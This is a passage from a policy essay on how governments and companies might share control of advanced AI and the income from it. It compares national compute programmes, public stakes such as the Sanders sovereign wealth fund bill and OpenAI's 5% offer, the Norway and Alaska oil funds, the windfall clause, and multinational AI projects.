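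Approved start-ups clearly gain, and part of the subsidy goes to cloud companies that might have rented out their chips anyway. Officials choose which projects qualify, which gives them some power over what gets built. Still, this is the clearest case of a government spending money on access to chips. The 38,000 chips are fewer than half as many as Stargate was running in Texas at the end of 2025, and most come from the same American supplier.

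Europe plans to build AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies would pay most of the cost, and public users would receive some of the computing time. None is running, but Europeans can already use a network of smaller "AI factories" around public supercomputers. The largest of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Researchers and small companies can apply for time on the network, often for free. A successful European start-up may still rent from an American cloud company once it needs more computing time than it was granted.

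A Chatham House paper sets out four options for *middle powers*, countries with some international influence but no prospect of leading in AI. A country can specialise in something others need, as the Netherlands does with chipmaking machines. It can align itself with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has. It can share the cost with neighbours, as the European Union tries to. Or it can hedge, as Japan does by using American cloud services while building its own models for government services.

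Specialising gives the most bargaining power, but few countries have that choice, and those that do can lose it. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million. Chatham House calls Britain's failure to keep it a major strategic loss and wants governments to be able to block such sales. Beijing applied a harsh version of this approach to Manus. Founders might respond by starting future companies in other countries.

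The paper cites the Emirates as proof that a country can align from a position of strength and be a "valued partner, not a vassal state". The clause about G42's nationality is a serious test of that judgement. Chatham House advises countries to put the terms in writing and to agree in advance when a partner may suspend them, but a written exemption is of limited help if it expires and depends on an undefined condition.

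Open-weight models have made hedging easier because no foreign government can switch them off. But a ministry still needs skilled staff and chips to run them, and the November rule shows that chips may become harder to get even for a country that has done nothing wrong. Sharing can give a group of countries enough buying power to resist pressure, but in Europe twenty-seven governments have to agree first, and most of their businesses already depend on American cloud providers.

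In its separate work on the AI market, Chatham House is more hopeful about middle powers. It expects rising defence budgets and distrust of foreign suppliers to help more countries build their own industries, especially if cheap, good-enough models come to matter more than the best ones. It admits that this is speculative.

| | Who directs | Who gets access | Where the income goes | What exists |
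|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Companies, under growing pressure from the White House | Paying customers, with the riskiest functions kept for officials and vetted partners | Company owners, cloud firms and chipmakers | Frontier models and large data centres, but no central AGI programme |
| China | Companies, within limits the party sets | Anyone with enough compute, for open models | Companies and their investors, including local governments | Competitive open models, on weaker chips |
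| United Arab Emirates | State-backed firms, with Washington controlling the chips | Mostly American companies, and local users through them | Emirati funds, American partners and suppliers | Working data centres, with most of Stargate UAE still to come |
| India | The state chooses users, and private firms run the machines | Approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies | Cloud companies and the start-ups they serve | About 38,000 chips for rent |
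| European Union | The Commission and member states | Researchers and companies that win computing time | Users, and mostly foreign chip suppliers | Smaller AI factories, but no gigafactory |

### Gains that nobody can count yet

The table's entries on access rest on better evidence than those on income, because licences, model shutdowns and downloads leave records. The gains from AI are harder to trace because few governments have received much money from it, and none has yet had to decide what to do with a large AI surplus. AI companies' sales figures also leave out consumer surplus. If AI saves a clinic staff time, they do not show whether the clinic treated more patients, cut its prices or dismissed a receptionist.

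The United States has more private companies than China at the frontier of AI, but it also has better chips, richer customers and more capital, so comparing the two countries does not show that private ownership explains the American lead. There is no publicly known state-led AGI programme to compare with either country, though a secret one could exist. One on the scale of the Manhattan Project is unlikely, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give, but a classified team of fifty people inside an existing company would be much harder to spot.

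More evidence about who holds control will come from several deadlines in early 2027. The American companies are due to have their auditors and minimum standards in place by the end of January, and Clayton's group should report around the same time. Foreign data centres with large Chinese customers will need licences by mid-February, and G42's exemption ends in April. Evidence about income will take longer because it has to come from tax receipts, company accounts and wage surveys, most of which appear a year or more after the money changes hands.

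## Proposals for sharing the gains and the control

Most of the income from advanced AI has not been earned yet, so governments can still agree how to divide it before anyone knows who the winners will be. The proposals range from a small public shareholding to a full takeover, and from one company's promise to a jointly owned international project. They can be compared by asking who would own the developers, who would vote on their decisions, who would receive the money, and what would stop a later government from changing the terms.

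### The stakes governments already hold

In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid mostly with grants Intel was already due to receive. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* valued the holding at $67 billion in July 2026. If that is right, the paper gain is about $58 billion, or $170 for each US resident. Residents have received none of it, since the government would have to sell the shares first, and the proceeds would go into the general budget unless Congress decided otherwise.

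Washington has also taken a share of revenue from chip exports. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there and set the share at 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration turned the charge into an import tariff, which it could collect because the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. A revenue share brings in money even when the seller makes no profit, but it gives the government no votes in the company. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security officials might want to refuse. In late 2026 Washington still allowed only limited H200 shipments, so there was little revenue to share.

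OpenAI has offered the government something closer to the Intel deal. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had suggested giving up 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The other leading AI companies would do the same, and all the shares would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, and that it was unclear whether the other companies would agree. The plan might need an act of Congress.

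Neither side has announced a deal. After the September accord, TIME asked Trump about the government taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, a source had told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

Other countries are using public support to buy a share of their own developers. Canada's government said in 2026 that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in the Toronto company Cohere, in stages and through a state-owned corporation. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake* quotes the country's AI minister saying the deal gives Canadians a "seat at the table". India might take a small stake in Sarvam, which trained its models with subsidised compute, though this had been reported but not agreed when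 Kalash (2026) described it in July in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*. He thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that a state that supplies the compute could ask for part of the value it helps create.

### What 5% and 50% would pay

Suppose an American AI company makes $100 billion a year in after-tax profit and pays all of it to shareholders. The United States has about 340 million residents.

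| Public holding | Income for the public | Each US resident | Each person abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 billion | $15 | Nothing |
| 50% | $50 billion | $147 | Nothing |
| 50%, shared with the whole world | $50 billion | $6 | $6 |

These are upper limits, because a growing company usually spends much of its profit on new data centres. Such companies would need combined profits of $680 billion a year to pay every US resident $1,000 from a 50% holding, or $6.8 trillion a year from a 5% holding.

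Ordinary taxation would bring in more than the smaller stake. If the company paid the full federal rate of 21%, it would owe about $27 billion in tax on top of its $100 billion after-tax profit, more than five times the income from a 5% stake. One advantage of a stake is that its value rises as soon as investors expect future profits, whereas a profit tax collects nothing until the company earns them.

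People abroad would receive none of the payout under either American holding. If half the customers were foreign, as in the earlier demand example, they would supply about half the profit. They would still get any consumer surplus that remained at the company's prices.

### The Sanders plan

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June 2026. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax large AI companies in shares instead of cash. Each company would issue enough new shares to give a public fund half the total, so a company with 100 shares would create another 100. Someone who owned 20 of the original shares would go from owning 20% of the company to 10%. The same halving would apply to founders and to retired teachers who hold shares through a pension fund.

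Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the fund would also receive a matching share for every new share a company issued later, including those it gave to staff. Without that rule, companies could gradually dilute the public's half.

The tax would cover any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the fund would take half of the separated company. Google and Microsoft would have to reorganise much of their business in that time, because AI runs inside almost everything they sell.

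Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that would come to $350 billion a year, or slightly more than $1,000 per resident. (The monthly $1,000 in the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) is twelve times this amount.) To make the payments, the fund would have to collect dividends or sell shares. It would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. Reason points out that most of the businesses usually considered AI companies are not yet profitable. If the fund instead sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would fall from half to about 30% after ten years.

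The $7 trillion is also based on share prices from before the tax. Investors would probably pay less for a company whose public directors could put other goals ahead of profit. If prices fell by 40%, the annual payment would drop to about $620. In AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), Sanders said the public would lose no money "even if there is a bust in the bubble". He is right that the government would have no purchase price to lose, but households that had come to rely on the payments would lose income.

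The Sanders plan is at least as much about control as about income. A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and fill as many board seats as its shares allowed. With half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority, but could not pass one if every other shareholder objected. The fund would receive half of each class of shares, so a founder who now holds 60% of the votes through special shares would be left with 30%.

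The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four of the seven could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, publish their votes every quarter and hold no shares in AI companies. These rules are stronger than those for the Intel stake, but a party that controlled the White House and Congress could fill four seats with loyal members. The bill does not stagger the terms, so most of the commission could change at once.

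The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that protection may be weak. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two other independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although the law gave them similar protection. A later Congress could also repeal the arrangement by ordinary majority vote, if the president agreed.

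According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders can reintroduce it in the new Democratic Congress, but Trump could veto it.

### How Norway and Alaska protected their oil money

Supporters of public AI funds usually point to Norway and Alaska, which have both saved oil income for decades. They protected different things.

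Norway's fund received its first deposit in 1996 and is now worth about $2 trillion. The state puts all its net oil income into the fund, most of which comes from a 78% tax on oil companies' profits and from the state's own shares in the fields. The central bank manages the money and may invest it only abroad, so ministers cannot use it to rescue a Norwegian firm or reward a supporter. The fund may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any one company.

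Norwegian governments may take money out of the fund only through the national budget. Since 2001 they have aimed to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they estimated at 4% a year until 2017 and 3% since then. At 3%, the fund provides about $60 billion a year, or more than $10,000 per Norwegian, which the government spends on public services instead of sending cheques.

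The spending rule is a political guideline, not part of the constitution, and it allows extra spending in bad years. Governments went over the limit after the financial crisis and during the pandemic. The rule has lasted because the main parties agree with it, and another country cannot create that agreement by passing a law.

In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the process for excluding companies from the country's sovereign wealth fund on ethical grounds. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the process could force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. If a public fund depends on a few AI companies for its returns, its ethical rules may be hard to enforce.

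Alaska gave its fund stronger legal protection. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution requires at least a quarter of oil royalties to go into the fund, and the legislature cannot spend the principal without a statewide vote. But the legislature can spend the earnings, and an ordinary law, rather than the constitution, set the formula for residents' yearly dividend.

In 2016 Alaska was short of money because oil prices had fallen, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend. The state supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the dividend depended on annual budget decisions despite the formula. Legislators have argued over the amount almost every year since. The Sanders bill itself lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. (The 2022 payment included $662 to help with energy costs.)

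Alaska's fund still has over $89 billion in assets, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, so a 5% withdrawal would come to about $6,000 per resident. The state has no income tax, and most of what it withdraws now pays for government. The constitution has protected the fund much better than it has protected residents' dividend cheques, though Alaskans may be getting good value from the government spending.

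The Sanders plan has the same weakness. His bill authorises payments of 5% a year, but Congress would still have to approve the money and could decide how to divide it between cheques, housing and health care. The principal would be less protected than Alaska's, since an ordinary law could allow it to be spent.

Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a more basic objection in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. He says Norway and Alaska saved income from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders replies that AI is also a public resource because companies trained it on humanity's books, art and code. That is a good argument for some public payment, but not for setting it at half. The same argument would also justify paying Brazilians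 and Nigerians, who wrote some of that material but would receive nothing from his fund.

Norway invested its oil income in shares of thousands of companies, so a fall in the oil price does not wipe out its savings. If the AI industry collapsed, a fund that held only AI shares would lose value just as the collapse reduced tax revenue. The fund could sell some of its AI shares and buy other assets, but it would give up the votes attached to the shares it sold.

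### A state that owns, buys and regulates

A government that owns shares in an AI company may also be its customer, its safety regulator and the enforcer of competition law. Suppose the company breaks a safety rule and regulators fine it $10 billion. Private shareholders would bear the whole loss if the state owned no shares, but only $5 billion if it owned half, with the rest coming out of the public's holding. The fine would then have to be $20 billion to cost private shareholders $10 billion. With a 5% state stake, the effect is small because private shareholders would still bear $9.5 billion of the original fine.

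The conflict is worse when victims seek compensation. If a court ordered the half-public company to pay injured people $10 billion, the public fund would lose $5 billion, so officials who wanted larger dividends would have a reason to oppose the claim.

A public fund that owns a share of every competitor can also profit from higher prices that hurt the public. In the earlier demand example, two competing firms earned about 711 each before development costs, and their users gained about 1,422. If the firms acted as a single monopolist, they would earn 1,600 together and users would gain 800. The income of a fund that owned half of both firms would rise from about 711 to 800. Users would lose about 622, half of it at home, so the public as a whole would be worse off. Managers who judged the fund by its dividends would still welcome the higher price. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by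 forbidding the commission to vote in ways that coordinate competitors.

Kalash proposes keeping public stakes passive. A separate fund would hold the shares, rather than the ministry that regulates the companies or buys from them. The law would cap or suspend the fund's votes, and any directors it appointed would have a narrow financial duty. The companies would get no protection from competition law, liability or bankruptcy, and no preference in government contracts. Part of the public's return could come as compute for universities and small companies, so that access is shared as well as income.

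These rules would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because a finance minister would still know what the shares were worth. They would also rule out the power to block harmful decisions, which is what Sanders wants most. It is very hard to design a public stake that is strong enough to steer a company but passive enough to leave regulators independent.

Kalash also says companies might volunteer a small share of their stock because it could cost them less than strict regulation or a forced break-up. OpenAI was discussing its 5% offer when the government had asked it to limit the release of a new model. There is no evidence that the company wanted leniency in return, but outsiders could not easily tell if it did.

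### Full nationalisation

Ackerman's best argument for a full state takeover is that it would make AI development more accountable. Citizens cannot vote out a company's owners, and a company that might make trillions from a risky model has a strong incentive to play down the risk. Public ownership would remove that profit motive, and a legislature could require the company to show what it was building.

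A government takeover would not guarantee that the legislature scrutinized the project or that officials told it the truth, as the secret funding of the atomic bomb showed. It would also concentrate power in the way Forethought fears a single project would. Ackerman's argument therefore supports taking power away from a few owners more clearly than giving all of it to the executive branch. The argument would be more convincing if it included a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposed, with the power to stop a training run, and gave courts and legislators access to classified work.

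Buying OpenAI and Anthropic would also be expensive for the government. In the first half of 2026, they were together valued at about $1.8 trillion, or more than $5,300 per US resident. If the government paid much less than that, the companies would sue under the constitutional rule that the government must pay fairly for property it takes, and investors would be wary of funding the next technology.

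Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at R Street, takes the opposite view and told Reason that even the Sanders bill was "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". His strongest argument is that success in an industry depends more on pleasing officials when they own part of it. The largest firms can afford the best lobbyists, and a state that owns shares in those firms has a reason to protect them from newcomers.

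However, the government can already do favours without owning anything. The commerce department decides which companies may import chips into the United Arab Emirates, and the Pentagon chooses which developers get classified work. Keeping AI private would leave those powers in place. Thierer's objection applies at least as well to the smaller deals. A general tax treats every company above a threshold alike, while a 5% stake that a chief executive negotiates with a president leaves much more room for favours. On this point, the modest OpenAI proposal may be worse than the radical Sanders one, unless Congress writes the terms and applies them to every company.

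### The windfall clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a *windfall clause*, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The clause would pay people in other countries, while the proposals above would pay no one outside the country that adopted them. A company that doubts it will ever earn so much gives up little by signing early.

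One of their illustrative schedules worked like income tax bands. The company would give nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, somewhat less than today, the company with a $100 billion profit in the earlier example would owe nothing. A company with profits of $5 trillion would owe $809 billion, or about $100 for every person on Earth.

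The clause would share income with the poorest countries but give them no say over the technology. It would bind only companies that signed it, and no leading AI company is known to have done so. A signing company's home government could also tax the profits before they were shared, or take over the company.

OpenAI's history shows how such promises can weaken. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in a 2025 restructuring that left the non-profit with about 26% of the company. That stake may be worth more than the old promise, but the people the promise was meant to help had no vote on the change.

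### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies building AGI sell shares to people worldwide, under rules set by the companies' home government. Foreign governments, including rivals, could also invest, with each country perhaps limited to 20% of a company.

Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted common rules for responsible AI, with some class C shares for founders. If a company had a million class A shares and a thousand class C shares, the class C holders would have half the votes but only about 0.1% of the profit.

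Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership, and would be about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

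That comparison does not show who gains. A French or Japanese saver would do better under open investment, but an American with no savings would own nothing, whereas a national project would give them an equal share. A farm worker in Malawi with no savings would own nothing under either arrangement. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them, and expects taxes on the profits to spread the gains further.

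Bostrom proposes several ways to stop a government from changing the terms. The US government would promise, ideally in a treaty, not to seize the company or impose punitive taxes. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares, giving them a reason to defend the arrangement. Some data centres would be abroad, where the host countries could seize them if it broke its promise. He also mentions hardware that several parties could jointly disable remotely.

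The same protections, if strong enough to stop a greedy ruler, might also stop an elected legislature from sharing the gains at home. If AI replaced much of the income that workers pay tax on, a government would need to tax AI profits heavily to support its people, and foreign shareholders might call that confiscation. The treaty would have to set a limit on such taxes in advance.

Owning shares would not guarantee access to the AI. Bostrom accepts that the home government might restrict foreign sales of the best systems. A foreigner with shares in Anthropic would have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 like anyone else, and would also have borne part of the lost income. Because of this risk, Bostrom expects rivals to keep building their own AI, though perhaps with less urgency.

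The plan needs fewer new institutions than the others. Google and Meta already sell shares to the public, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to do so in 2026.

### A project of middle powers

Countries that don't want to depend on an American company could build their own AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published through Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with some AI strength. Members would pool chips, researchers and data to train frontier models. They would govern the project together and have guaranteed access to the results.

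Countries that develop AI together would save the most on training. If ten countries each need a model that costs 6 billion to train, they can spend 60 billion separately or 6 billion together, though each would still need chips to run the model.

Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster it runs on will cost $20.6 billion. These figures don't quite support their claim that no bridge power could stay at the frontier alone without something close to a wartime economy, since $20.6 billion is about 0.4% of Germany's yearly output. Staying at the frontier would cost several times more than one cluster, but a shortage of chips and experienced researchers looks like a bigger obstacle than money.

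The partnership would start far behind the United States in compute. The blueprint estimates that the other G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, against 1,079,000 for the United States. The plan relies on five European gigafactories by 2027, but none was running in December 2026. The blueprint's most encouraging figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. However, that count includes anyone who left long ago for a well-paid job in California, and some of them may not want to move back.

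The value of the partnership also depends on how good the free alternative is. Abecassis and colleagues say in one place that open models trail closed ones by more than six months, and in another that some lag by only three. If the gap stayed that small and Chinese companies kept publishing their weights, many countries would do better to spend the money on chips than on the partnership. The partnership is more like insurance in case those companies stop publishing.

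"Collective governance" could divide votes in several ways. If one member paid 40% of the cost and four paid 15% each, equal votes would give the largest payer 20% of the votes, while votes in proportion to contribution would give it 40%. Intelsat's founders allocated votes by use, which favoured the United States. Members would also have to decide whether a government that left could keep a copy of the model's weights. A copy would protect it from being cut off, but the others could not then stop it from selling the model.

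### An allied public-private partnership

An allied partnership would work with the American companies instead of competing with them. Private companies would presumably keep building the models in the alliance of democracies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour. Allies would get data centres, orders for their suppliers and perhaps a better claim to access to the models.

An ally's return would depend on its contract. An ally that supplied a tenth of the capital could ask for a tenth of the computing time, a tenth of the profit, or only rent for the land. Guaranteed computing time would help its hospitals and companies even if companies in California kept the profits. But the United States would control most of the chips and could suspend exports, so an ally would want the right to keep running the machines on its own soil during a dispute. The supply-chain declaration of November 2026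 gave the United States' nine partners duties but did not give them this right.

### What each proposal offers outsiders

| Proposal | Who owns | Who votes | Who receives the money | What protects the terms | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% public stake | Private investors, and the state for 5% | Mostly private investors | Investors, and residents if a law says so | Nothing yet, as no law exists | Neither income nor control |
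| Sanders plan | Half the public fund, half private investors | The commission and private investors | Investors and US residents | An ordinary law and fixed terms for commissioners | Neither, unless they own shares |
| Full nationalisation | The state | The government | The treasury | Elections and courts | Neither |
| Windfall clause | Private investors | Private investors | Investors, then people worldwide above a threshold | A contract | Income, but no control |
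| Open global investment | Investors worldwide | Shareholders, with extra votes for some | Shareholders, and governments through tax | Treaties, foreign owners and data centres abroad | Both, for those who can buy in |
| Middle-power project | Member countries | Members, under rules they agree | Members and their companies | An agreement, and copies of the weights if members hold them | Neither by right |
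| Allied partnership | Mostly private companies | Companies, within American rules | Companies and allied hosts | Contracts, which export rules can override | Neither by right |

Outsiders might still gain something from the last two. A middle-power project could sell its models more cheaply than American companies do, or publish the weights, and a second supplier would give everyone more bargaining power. But the members could later reverse the choices that produced these gains, although they could not take back weights already published.

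The proposals can also be combined so that one provides what another lacks. A middle-power project could adopt a windfall clause for countries outside it. A public fund could hold non-voting shares while an independent regulator kept the power to stop a training run, which would separate the public's income from its control over safety. An American fund could set aside a fixed part of its payout for people abroad, but Congress would have to renew the arrangement each year, and those people could not vote in congressional elections.
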